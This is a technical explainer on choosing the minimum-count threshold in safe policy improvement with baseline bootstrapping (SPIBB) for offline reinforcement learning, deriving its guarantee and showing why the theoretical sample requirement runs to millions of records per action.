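# The minimum-count threshold in safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping: how to choose it and how far its sample requirement can be lowered

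## What is the count threshold, and what does it decide?

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. SPIBB computes a new policy from a fixed set of records produced by a policy already in use, the baseline. The new policy follows the baseline wherever the records contain too few tries of an action. The count threshold, N∧, sets how many tries are enough.

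*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed the method for settings where a new policy can't easily be tested before it is used. In crop management or clinical tests, results may take years to appear, and software that runs on many separate devices is slow to patch, so a bad policy would stay in use for a long time. Researchers call learning under these conditions offline or batch reinforcement learning.

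### The setting

The model is a Markov decision process with a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. At each step, the agent (the decision-maker) is in a state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so with γ = 0.95 a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.60 of its value.

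A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Its performance ρ(π, M) in a process M is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the initial state. The value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, no discounted sum can exceed R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. The value bound V_max is any known upper limit on the absolute value of these sums, and it may be smaller than R_max/(1−γ).

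In the 2019 paper's first test problem, for example, an agent moves on a grid of 25 squares from the bottom left corner to the top right, where it earns a reward of 1. Every other reward is 0. Its four actions are up, down, left and right. A move goes in the requested direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.10. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has a performance of 0.6, and the baseline in the experiment has 0.4.

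The learner does not have the true probabilities. It has a data set D of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Write N(s,a) for the number of times the pair of state s and action a occurs in D, and N(s,a,s′) for the number of those occurrences that led to s′. The estimated model M̂ is the Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies:

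P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

If the records show 40 tries of "up" in some square and 31 of them ended one square higher, the estimated probability of that outcome is 31/40 = 0.775. Laroche and colleagues also estimate rewards from the records, using the mean. Some later work, including *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023), treats the rewards as known and estimates only the transitions.

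### Why the best policy in the estimated model can be a bad one

Laroche and colleagues use the name Basic RL for the method of treating the estimated model as the true process and computing the best policy in it. This method is unreliable when some state-action pairs appear only rarely in the records. Suppose the records contain a single try of "left" in some square, and the agent happened to slip sideways, towards the goal. The true probability of that slip is 0.10, but in the estimated model it is 1 because the only recorded try ended that way. The model therefore treats "left" as a perfectly reliable way to move towards the goal.

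Any one such accident is unlikely, but a large process has many chances to produce one. If twenty actions each lead somewhere valuable one time in ten, and each appears once in the data, the probability that at least one looks like a sure success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A procedure that maximises estimated value will tend to find such an action and build the policy around it.

Collecting more data does not quickly fix this, because the data come from the baseline's own actions. If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.01, its state must be visited about 2,500 times for the expected number of tries to reach 25. Laroche and colleagues found state-action pairs that occurred only once or twice even in their big data sets. They attribute the failures of Basic RL on the grid to these pairs. Basic RL beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies. *Reliability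 in Reinforcement Learning*, a Microsoft Research post for general readers, compares the problem to the glitches that learning programs find and exploit in video games. In offline learning, the glitch may exist only because of a gap in the data, and a policy that relies on it fails in the real environment.

### The goal as a formula

Safe policy improvement asks for a new policy π′ that with high probability does not fall noticeably below the baseline π_b in the true process M:

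Pr[ ρ(π′, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The admissible loss ζ is how far the new policy may fall below the baseline without violating the guarantee. The failure probability δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. This probability can be taken over data sets, since another run of the baseline would have produced a different data set, and so a different estimated model and a different π′. Laroche and colleagues start from another interpretation, in which the data set is fixed and the probability is over the processes that could have produced it.

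How much a "safe" policy guarantees in this sense depends on both ζ and δ. On the grid, where the baseline performance is 0.4, a guarantee with ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 permits a new policy that scores 0.35, and in one case out of twenty it permits any score. With ζ = 0.4 the guarantee would be vacuous, because no policy on this grid can score below 0, so none can lose more than 0.4 relative to the baseline.

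The formula also measures the new policy only against the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and puts no lower bound on the actual safety of the resulting policy. If the baseline steers into a hazard one time in fifty, a new policy that does the same can still satisfy the formula.

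### The threshold and the bootstrapped pairs

Before SPIBB, the available proof of such a guarantee needed a minimum number of samples for every state-action pair. A baseline that avoids some actions will hardly ever leave records of that kind. SPIBB lets the requirement fail on part of the pairs and rules out any change of behaviour there. The set of these pairs is

B = { (s,a) : N(s,a) < N∧ }

and its members are the bootstrapped pairs. (The statistical technique of the same name, which resamples data, plays no part here.) For every pair in B the new policy copies the baseline's probability, π′(a|s) = π_b(a|s). The remaining pairs are free, and in each state the new policy may redistribute the probability that the baseline gave to the free actions as a group. Copying requires that the learner have the baseline's probabilities, or at least a good estimate of them.

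Papers differ on how to treat a pair whose count equals the threshold. Laroche and colleagues leave it free, while Wienhöft and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues put it into B. At a threshold of 20 or 1,000, this changes the count needed to leave a pair free by only one sample. The choice matters more at a threshold of zero, where it decides whether pairs that never appear in the data are free or in B.

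### One improvement step

The main algorithm, Π_b-SPIBB, uses policy iteration to find the best policy in the estimated model among those that respect the copying rule. It starts from the baseline and alternates between computing the current policy's values Q(s,a) in the estimated model and shifting probability in each state towards the actions with higher values, until nothing changes. The counts do not change during the computation, so B stays the same.

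In a given state, the second operation copies the baseline's probability for each bootstrapped action. It then gives the baseline's total probability for all free actions to the free action with the highest value. The other free actions get zero probability.

The appendix of the 2019 paper works through a state with four actions. Their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Actions 1 and 4 are bootstrapped, so they keep 0.1 and 0.2. Actions 2 and 3 are free, and their combined probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 goes to action 3, which has the higher estimate of the two. The new probabilities are 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. Action 4 gains nothing despite having the highest estimate, and action 1 loses nothing despite having the lowest, because too few records support either estimate.

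The paper gives no counts for this example. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to the state, with the four actions taken 10, 40, 30 and 20 times, in line with the baseline's probabilities. Any threshold from 21 to 30 then reproduces the paper's case, and other thresholds change the outcome. The table shows our calculations of the same step for five thresholds. The fourth column gives the average value of the action chosen in this state, according to the estimates. The last column recalculates that average assuming that the recorded results for action 4 were lucky and its true value is 1, while the other three estimates are correct.

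| N∧ | Bootstrapped actions | New probabilities of actions 1 to 4 | Average value, as estimated | Average value if action 4 is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1 and 4 | 0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 35 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 50 | all | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 lets the new policy change the probability of action 4, which rises to 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. If the estimate for action 4 is right, the state's value is 3.7 under the new policy and 2.6 under the baseline. If the estimate is wrong in the way supposed, the values are 1.0 and 2.0. With a threshold of 25, the new policy beats the baseline by 0.4 in both cases, because both policies take action 4 with probability 0.2 and an error about its value affects them equally. But the new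 policy then misses the further improvement available when action 4 really is as good as estimated.

At a threshold of 35, only action 2 is still free. The policy stays the same because action 2 receives the free actions' total baseline probability, which is its own 0.4. The policy in a state can change only if at least two actions there are free. If the baseline always takes the same action in a state, the other actions never appear in the data, so Π_b-SPIBB cannot change the policy there at any threshold above zero.

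A variant, Π_≤b-SPIBB, may also reduce the probability of rare actions, but it has no proven guarantee. In the paper's example, it moves action 1's probability of 0.1 to action 3.

### The two ends of the scale

The threshold's effect on the whole computation shows in the equation that the values satisfy once policy iteration has finished. In the estimated model,

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) · U(s′)

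where R̂(s,a) is the estimated reward and U(s′) is the worth of arriving in s′:

U(s′) = [sum of π_b(a′|s′) · Q(s′,a′) over bootstrapped a′] + m(s′) · [largest Q(s′,a′) among free a′]

Here m(s′) is the total probability that the baseline gives to the free actions in s′. When no pair is bootstrapped, the first bracket is zero and m(s′) is 1. The equation then becomes the ordinary one for the best policy in the estimated model, so a threshold of zero gives Basic RL, which is vulnerable to lucky accidents in the data. When every pair is bootstrapped, the second term is zero and the equation gives the baseline's values.

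At the lower end, state-action pairs that never occur in the data need a convention, because their estimate P̂ is zero divided by zero. For Basic RL, Laroche and colleagues first assigned such pairs the highest possible value, V_max. This gave awful results because the learned policy sought out every untried action, so they then used the lowest value, −V_max. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, remove the action from the estimated model in that state. The Python implementation *spibb.py* lets the new policy change a pair's probability only if the pair's count exceeds N∧, so even at a threshold of zero an untried action keeps the baseline's probability. If the baseline takes such an action 2% of the time, so will the new policy, whereas Basic RL with the pessimistic convention would drop it whenever a recorded action looks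 better.

If the threshold is higher than every count, the algorithm returns the baseline. The goal then holds with ζ = 0 and no risk of failure, but the data do nothing to improve the policy.

Between these ends, raising N∧ can only add pairs to B. A lower threshold therefore permits every policy that a higher one does, so the best performance attainable in the estimated model never rises as the threshold increases. Performance in the true process can rise or fall, and in the last column of the table it is highest at the middle threshold. The theorem behind the goal formula gives a loss ζ for each threshold.

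The rule is also a blunt one. With N∧ = 25, an action with 24 records keeps its old probability exactly, while one with 26 may take over all the free probability in its state. Nor does the count register how scattered the outcomes were, so an action that led to the same square 24 times out of 24 stays bootstrapped all the same. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, object to this two-way sorting as needlessly conservative. In their version each state has an error budget ε, and the new policy must satisfy

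Σ_a e(s,a) · |π′(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks as the count grows. A rare action may then change a little and a common one a lot. The hard threshold is the special case in which e(s,a) is infinite for bootstrapped pairs and ε/2 for free ones: the absolute changes in one state never add up to more than 2, so the free actions can never exhaust the budget.

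## How does the threshold enter the guarantee?

Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper links the count threshold to the goal formula. According to the theorem, the policy π′ that Π_b-SPIBB computes falls below the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

ζ = [4·V_max / (1−γ)] · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π′, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and log is the natural logarithm. The first part is an error term that allows for the difference between the estimated model and the true process, and it shrinks as N∧ grows. The last bracket is the measured improvement, the amount by which the new policy beats the baseline in the estimated model.

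Laroche and colleagues adapted the proof from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016), which bounded the loss for data sets that cover every state-action pair well.

### How far the observed frequencies can be off

For a state-action pair with n records and k possible successors, the L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of the successors. In the earlier example, 31 of 40 tries of "up" went up. If one of the other nine went down and four went to each side, the estimated probabilities are 0.775, 0.025, 0.10 and 0.10. The true ones are 0.75, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, so the L1 error is 0.05. The L1 error is at most 2, which it reaches when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

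Weissman's inequality, from a 2003 technical report by Tsachy Weissman and others at Hewlett-Packard Labs, limits the probability of a large L1 error:

Pr[ L1 error ≥ ε ] ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−n·ε²/2)

The factor 2^k comes from the absolute values. A sum of k absolute differences equals the largest total one can get by putting a plus or minus sign in front of each difference, and there are 2^k ways to choose the signs. For each choice, the total is the gap between an average of n independent terms, each +1 or −1, and its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, this gap reaches ε with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). Adding these probabilities over all choices of signs gives the result. The all-plus and all-minus choices drop out because their totals are zero, since both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

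*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates a sharper form of the inequality, with exponent −nφε²/4, where φ is at least 2 and grows as the distribution becomes more lopsided. If one outcome has probability 0.9, φ is about 2.75, and the same confidence requires about 27% fewer records than with φ = 2. The SPIBB proof uses the worst case, φ = 2, because the learner doesn't know the true distribution.

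The error bound has to hold at all pairs at once. Petrik and colleagues therefore give each of the |S|·|A| pairs an equal share of the failure probability, δ/(|S||A|), and solve for ε. They put |S| in place of k, since any state might be a successor. They treat the rewards as known. Laroche and colleagues estimate them as well and have an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which leaves enough room for errors in the mean rewards. At every pair with at least N∧ records, the L1 error is then at most

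ε = √( (2/N∧) · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) )

and the error in the mean reward is at most ε·R_max.

Weissman's inequality adds two assumptions at this step. The first is that the process is fixed and the data vary, so the guarantee is over data sets, although Laroche and colleagues describe their bounds as Bayesian. The second is that each pair has a fixed number of independent draws. In a recorded run, the number of draws is random and can depend on earlier outcomes, which the 2019 proof doesn't account for.

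### The older condition: enough records everywhere

Suppose for the moment that every pair has at least N∧ records. Any given policy will have somewhat different values in the true process and in the estimated model, because the next state follows slightly different probabilities. No state is worth more than V_max in absolute value, so an L1 error of ε changes the expected value of the next state by at most ε·V_max. The same error can recur at every later step, and the discounted repetitions add up to a factor of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). With known rewards and V_max = R_max/(1−γ), the proof of Petrik and colleagues gives

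|ρ(π, M) − ρ(π, M̂)| ≤ γ·ε·V_max / (1−γ)

This holds for all policies simultaneously. It has to, because the learner uses the data to choose its policy, and a bound for one policy fixed in advance wouldn't cover that choice.

Now apply the bound to two policies, the best one in the estimated model and the truly best one. The model may overrate the first by γεV_max/(1−γ) and underrate the second by the same amount. As the model ranks the first at least as high, its true performance is at most 2γεV_max/(1−γ) below the optimum. Laroche and colleagues turn this into a condition on the counts. Setting the loss equal to ζ, replacing the factor γ by 1 and solving for the number of records gives

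N(s,a) ≥ [8·V_max² / (ζ²·(1−γ)²)] · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) for every pair (s,a)

If a data set meets this condition, even Basic RL is safe. The policy it learns performs within ζ of the optimal policy, which is a stronger guarantee than the goal formula requires.

But a single rare action can violate the condition. If a state-action pair has no records, its L1 error may be 2, and with γ = 0.95 the bound on the loss becomes 76·V_max. No two policies can differ by more than 2·V_max, so the guarantee is vacuous. Laroche and colleagues note that the older theorem would have given a trivial bound in all of their experiments.

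### Folding the bootstrapped steps into options

Copying the baseline at the bootstrapped pairs isn't enough to prove the theorem. Both policies still visit these pairs, so their values in the estimated model depend on transition probabilities that may be far off. The proof therefore redefines what counts as a step.

It uses options, which are courses of action that can last several steps. An option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For each action a, the proof defines an option o_a that may start wherever a is free:

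1. The agent takes action a.
2. In the state s′ that it reaches, the option stops with probability m(s′), the total probability that the baseline gives to the free actions there.
3. If the option doesn't stop, the agent takes one of the bootstrapped actions in s′, in the baseline's proportions, and step 2 applies again in the next state.

When an option stops, the policy chooses a free action, which starts the next option. The result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can take varying amounts of time. Every policy that obeys the copying rule corresponds to a policy over these options, and vice versa. Every decision in this process concerns pairs with at least N∧ records.

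For example, let a free action a in state s lead to x or y with probability 0.5 each. In x, the baseline takes a bootstrapped action b with probability 0.2 and two free actions with probability 0.4 each. Action b leads to z or w with equal probability. In y, z and w, every action is free. The option o_a then ends in these states:

| End state | Probability | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0.5 | 1 |
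| x | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1 |
| z | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 2 |
| w | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 2 |

Suppose the threshold is 150, the data contain 1,000 records of a in s, and the agent reaches x only by taking a in s. Action b then has about 100 records, too few for it to be free. This does little harm, because only one in ten runs of o_a passes through b. The proof requires the distribution over the four end states, and the data contain 1,000 samples of it.

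Each time a occurs in s, the stretch of the record up to the next free action is a sample of the option o_a, but only if the baseline collected the data. If a policy that takes b half the time had collected the data instead, the recorded stretches would end in z and w far more often than runs of o_a do. Laroche and colleagues state this requirement in a footnote to the proof.

Weissman's inequality carries over to options with little change. Each outcome is weighted by its discount, γ if it takes one step and γ² if it takes two, so each term in the signed sums lies between −γ and γ, and Hoeffding's bound still applies.

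One step in the published proof is not fully justified. Weissman's inequality applies to the frequencies of whole stretches, but the estimated model multiplies one-step frequencies by the baseline's known probabilities. In the example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 tries of a led to x and the baseline happened to take b in 120 of those 500 cases. Counting stretches gives 0.12 as the probability of passing through b, while the estimated model gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The proof bounds the error of the first kind of estimate but then uses the second. The second is exactly right here, so the discrepancy may well be harmless, but the paper does not prove this in general.

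### The value error and the surmised factor of two

Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper repeats the calculation of the value error for options. A decision can now go wrong in two ways. The model may misjudge where the option ends, which costs at most ε·V_max as before. It may also misjudge the reward that the agent collects while the option runs. An option can run for a long time, so this reward may be as large as V_max, and the error in it as large as ε·V_max. Together they come to 2ε·V_max per decision. Each option takes at least one step, so the discounted repetitions still add up to no more than 1/(1−γ):

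|ρ(π, M) − ρ(π, M̂)| ≤ 2·ε·V_max / (1−γ)

Laroche and colleagues surmise that the 2 is unnecessary and that ε·V_max/(1−γ) would do, but add that this "still has to be proven".

There is good reason to expect this, because the rewards during an option and after it share one total. An option that lasts t steps can collect at most (1−γ^t)·R_max/(1−γ), and everything afterwards is worth at most γ^t·R_max/(1−γ). These limits add up to R_max/(1−γ), whereas the lemma counts V_max twice. With V_max = R_max/(1−γ), this proves the surmise for options that always last one step. In general, an option's length varies from run to run. The lemma bounds the two errors separately, so its bound can combine the reward of a very long run with the mild discount of a very short one. A proof of the surmise would have to rule out that combination. Wienhöft and colleagues still used the larger bound in 2023.

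### Putting the two policies together

The baseline obeys its own copying rule, so the value bound applies to it as well as to the new policy:

ρ(π′, M) ≥ ρ(π′, M̂) − 2·ε·V_max/(1−γ)

ρ(π_b, M) ≤ ρ(π_b, M̂) + 2·ε·V_max/(1−γ)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Theorem 2, with 4·ε·V_max/(1−γ) as the error term. Both lines require the same frequencies to be accurate, so the failure probability remains δ. The argument also works if any other policy that obeys the copying rule replaces the baseline, so the new policy is within the error term of the best policy in the restricted set.

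The subtraction is cautious because it uses the worst case for the new policy and the best case for the baseline, even though both act in the same process. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, two policies share one uncertain state. Depending on how the uncertainty resolves, the baseline earns −10 or +10 and the other policy earns −9 or +11, so the other policy is better by 1 either way. Yet a test that compares its worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, rejects it. Taking the worst case of the difference would avoid the problem, but Petrik and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard to compute, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

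Theorem 2 is similarly conservative when the threshold is higher than every count, because the formula gives a positive ζ even though the new policy is the baseline itself.

### What raising the threshold does to ζ

The error term is proportional to 1/√N∧, so halving it requires quadrupling the threshold. A higher threshold can also reduce the measured improvement, so ζ can get better or worse, depending on which effect is larger.

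Suppose that at some threshold the error term is 0.20 and the measured improvement is 0.15. The new policy may then lose up to ζ = 0.05 relative to the baseline. At four times the threshold, the error term is 0.10. If the measured improvement falls only to 0.12, ζ is −0.02, so the theorem guarantees that the new policy beats the baseline by at least 0.02. If the measured improvement instead falls to 0.02, ζ is 0.08 and the guarantee is weaker than before. Raising the threshold between two neighbouring counts in the data lowers ζ without restricting the policy further, because the set of bootstrapped pairs doesn't change.

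The guarantee of strict improvement needs a condition that the theorem omits. In the proof, each run begins with a special option that follows the baseline from the initial state to the first free choice, but nothing ensures that the data contain N∧ samples of this option. For example, the first step of a process might lead to one of two separate regions with probability 0.5 each, and the data set might be a single very long run. Every pair in the region that the run entered may pass the threshold, and the estimated model gives that region probability 1 because the data contain only one opening. If the new policy improves on the baseline by 0.2 there, the measured improvement is 0.2, but the true improvement is 0.1 because half of all runs go to the other region, where the new policy copies the baseline. With an error term of 0.02, the theorem would incorrectly guarantee an improvement of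 at least 0.18.

Requiring at least N∧ recorded starts in the data set avoids this problem but adds one more item to the logarithm. The weaker statement that the loss is at most the error term holds even without those starts. It doesn't depend on the starting probabilities, because policy iteration makes the new policy at least as good as the baseline from every state in the estimated model.

### Why the constant is 32 instead of 8

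The measured improvement is known only after the algorithm has run. To find a threshold beforehand, Wienhöft and colleagues set it to zero and solve Theorem 2 for N∧:

N∧ = [32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1−γ)²)] · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ )

This expression is the same as the one in the older condition, except that its constant is four times as large. The difference arises because Lemma 1 allows twice the value error per policy, and the required count grows with the square of the error. If the guess about the lemma is right, the constant drops from 32 to 8.

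| Guarantee | Pairs that need the count | Value error allowed per policy | Constant | Within ζ of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition from Petrik and colleagues | all | ε·V_max/(1−γ) | 8 | the best policy of all |
| SPIBB as proven | the free pairs | 2·ε·V_max/(1−γ) | 32 | the best policy that obeys the copying rule |
| SPIBB if the surmise holds | the free pairs | ε·V_max/(1−γ) | 8 | the best policy that obeys the copying rule |

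The constant is larger in SPIBB's theorem because the theorem also applies to data with gaps. The older condition depends on the count of the rarest pair, which the user can check but not change, whereas SPIBB's threshold is a setting of the algorithm. On the 25-square grid, with V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 32 million records per free pair.

### Why the exponent is the number of states

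The term 2^|S| is the number of ways to choose signs in Weissman's inequality, with one sign for each possible outcome. On the grid, a move has at most four outcomes, so 2^4 looks like an obvious replacement for 2^25. Wienhöft and colleagues also treat the exponent as an overestimate of the largest branching factor.

This reading is correct for the older condition, where every decision is a single step and 2^k can replace 2^|S| if the user knows that no action has more than k successors.

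In SPIBB, the outcomes are the states in which an option can end. In the example with the four end states, a and b each have at most two successors, but o_a can end in four states. Options with longer runs of bootstrapped actions can end in more states. If every square of the grid has both a bootstrapped and a free action that the baseline sometimes takes, an option that starts in the centre can end in any of the 25 squares, since even the corners are only four moves away. Most of these endings may be very unlikely, but Weissman's inequality depends on the number of possible outcomes, however small their probabilities.

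The exponent can be smaller than |S| if it is at least the number of states in which an option can end. That number depends on which state-action pairs are bootstrapped, and so on the data and the threshold. A higher threshold leaves more bootstrapped pairs for an option to pass through, which can increase the exponent and therefore the threshold required. Using |S| avoids this circularity because no option can end in more than |S| states. Wienhöft and colleagues' two-successor bound uses a one-step count as the exponent, so its validity depends on how its proof handles options that end more than one step away.

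## Why does the guarantee ask for millions of samples per action?

With the measured improvement set to zero, Theorem 2 gives this threshold for a chosen admissible loss ζ and failure probability δ:

N∧ = [32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1−γ)²)] · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ )

Wienhöft and colleagues illustrate the formula with a hypothetical process with four actions, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, and they set ζ = δ = 0.1. The 25-square grid fits this description. The factor before the logarithm is 32/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 24.9, which gives the 32 million records per free pair. At one try per second, collecting them would take about a year for a single pair. Freeing all 100 pairs of the grid would take at least 3.2 billion recorded steps, and more if the baseline prefers some actions to others. The largest data sets that Laroche and colleagues generated for the grid held 10,000 runs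 from start to goal.

### How accurate the estimates have to be

The factor of 1.28 million reflects how small an L1 error the proof can tolerate. To keep the theorem's error term, 4·ε·V_max/(1−γ), at 0.1, the bound ε on the L1 error can be at most

ε = ζ·(1−γ) / (4·V_max) = 0.1 × 0.05 / 4 = 0.00125

while the largest possible L1 error is 2. Overestimates and underestimates each make up half of an L1 error, so no single probability may be off by more than 0.000625. If "up" succeeds with probability 0.75, its estimate has to lie between about 0.7494 and 0.7506. After n tries the standard deviation of that estimate is √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), which takes 480,000 tries to fall to 0.000625. Even then the estimate lands in the required range only about two times in three.

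The required count grows with 1/ε², so every margin in the proof enters squared. The table follows the factor 2/ε² as the margins accumulate.

| Margin in the proof | ε allowed | 2/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| A total loss of 0.1, if an error could strike only once | 0.1 | 200 |
| The error can recur at every step (factor 20) | 0.005 | 80,000 |
| Errors in rewards and in destinations add up (factor 2) | 0.0025 | 320,000 |
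| Both the new policy and the baseline may be misjudged (factor 2) | 0.00125 | 1,280,000 |

The third row is the factor of two that Laroche and colleagues suspect is unnecessary. Without it, the grid would need about 8 million records per free pair.

### How the number of states enters

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the contribution of 2^|S| can be separated from the rest. These values are calculated for the same example with different numbers of states:

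| States | log(2·\|S\|·\|A\|/δ) | log(2^\|S\|) | Sum | N∧ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.6 | 17.3 | 24.9 | 32 million |
| 100 | 9.0 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 693.1 | 704.4 | 902 million |

The first part barely changes, while the second is proportional to the number of states. Each additional state raises the requirement for every free pair by 1.28 million × 0.693, or about 890,000 records. Doubling the number of actions adds the same amount.

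A larger process also has more pairs. With 1,000 states and four actions, freeing every pair would take about 3.6 trillion steps, over a thousand times as many as for the grid. The two-successor bound of Wienhöft and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but at 100 states it still requires over 10 million samples per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

### Changing the loss, the discount factor and the failure probability

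For the grid, changing one setting at a time gives these thresholds:

| Setting changed | N∧ |
|---|---|
| none (ζ = 0.1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1) | 32 million |
| ζ = 0.2 | 8 million |
| ζ = 0.01 | 3.2 billion |
| γ = 0.9 | 8 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 800 million |
| δ = 0.01 | 35 million |
| δ = 0.000001 | 47 million |

The failure probability δ has little effect on the required count because it appears only inside the logarithm. The chance of a large estimation error falls exponentially with the number of records, so once a pair has the 32 million, another 2.9 million divide the failure probability by ten. Accepting more risk therefore lowers the requirement only slightly. Even at δ = 1, which is no guarantee, the formula gives 29 million.

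The rows for γ keep V_max at 1, which is right for the grid because the agent earns its only reward on arrival. When rewards come at every step, V_max can grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 at a fixed ζ then multiplies the threshold by 625 instead of 25.

The threshold depends on V_max and ζ only through their ratio, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the problem the same. Published versions of the formula can be checked against this property. Engelen and colleagues print ζ without its square, which makes the threshold ten times too low at ζ = 0.1.

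### What a small threshold guarantees

The thresholds in published experiments are nowhere near these numbers. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues show results for 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Theorem 2 can also be used in the other direction, to find the error term that belongs to a given threshold. On the grid with δ = 0.1, the calculation gives:

| N∧ | Error term |
|---|---|
| 5 | 253 |
| 10 | 179 |
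| 100 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 |
| 319,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 million | 0.4 |
| 32 million | 0.1 |

No return on the grid exceeds 1, so a guarantee that the new policy loses at most 179 is vacuous. Subtracting the measured improvement doesn't help, because the improvement can't exceed 1 either. At a threshold of 10, the bound on the L1 error is 2.23, which is above the maximum possible error of 2, so even transition probabilities invented without any data would satisfy it.

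An error term of 1 is still too large to rule out any policy, because no policy here can lose more than 0.4. If the measured improvement is zero, the guarantee starts to rule out bad policies only at about 2 million records per free pair. The best policy beats the baseline by 0.2, so if the estimated model is about right, the measured improvement is at most about 0.2. Guaranteeing that the new policy is no worse than the baseline then takes at least 8 million records per free pair.

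A second benchmark gives similar numbers. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, looked for a threshold that would give a meaningful guarantee on Wet Chicken, a problem with 25 states and five actions. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but must restart upstream if it goes over. The baseline scores 29.5, and they accepted a loss of 8. They centred the values around zero, which halves V_max to about 20 and cuts the threshold to a quarter.

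The researchers calculated N∧ = 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05, but the correct value is about 2.07 million. They used 0.95 in place of 0.05, and their printed formula omits the square on V_max. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion that Π_b-SPIBB would always return the baseline unless the data held far more than 10 million observations. They left the algorithm out of the test. Even with that much data, the guarantee would have been weak, since it allows a score as low as 21.5 and a policy that picks actions at random scores 20.7.

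### How the threshold became a tuned setting

A user who applied the formula to data sets of ordinary size would always get the baseline back. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat N∧ as a hyperparameter, a setting the user picks. Engelen and colleagues describe the usual practice as fixing N∧ and δ and then computing the possible loss. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) proposes a different algorithm, but its count threshold is also a hyperparameter.

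For their main experiments, Scholl and colleagues searched for the best-performing settings without regard to the guarantees. For Wet Chicken, the search gave a threshold of 7, about 1/300,000 of what their loss of 8 would require. With 7 records, the error term is over 4,000, while returns on this problem lie between 0 and 80. For the soft variants of SPIBB, the search gave δ = 1, at which the bound may fail every time.

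Other methods that rest on the same L1 bound have the same difficulty. Petrik and colleagues proposed a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues put the theoretical penalty at 100/√N(s,a), which is about 32 for an action with ten records, although the only reward is 1. They used 0.003/√N(s,a) instead. With a numerator of 0.004 or more, the learned policy avoided the goal, and with 0.002 or less, the method behaved like Basic RL.

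Theorem 2 remains true at a threshold of 10, and the algorithm still copies the baseline at the bootstrapped pairs, as the proof requires. But the bound is then so loose that any policy would satisfy it, so the theorem is no evidence that the new policy is safe. That evidence has to come from experiments in which the researchers know the true process and can measure how the new policy performs.

In tests on randomly generated processes with 50 states, Laroche and colleagues found that bad runs fell below a strong baseline by half the gap between it and the best policy. They write that the theory predicts this loss. But the threshold was 10, for which the error term is about 235 at δ = 0.1, so the theorem is consistent with a loss of any size and does not predict this one.

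### Why more successors need more records

The L1 error itself grows with the number of possible successors, so much of the growth with the number of states is not an artefact of the 2^|S| in Weissman's inequality.

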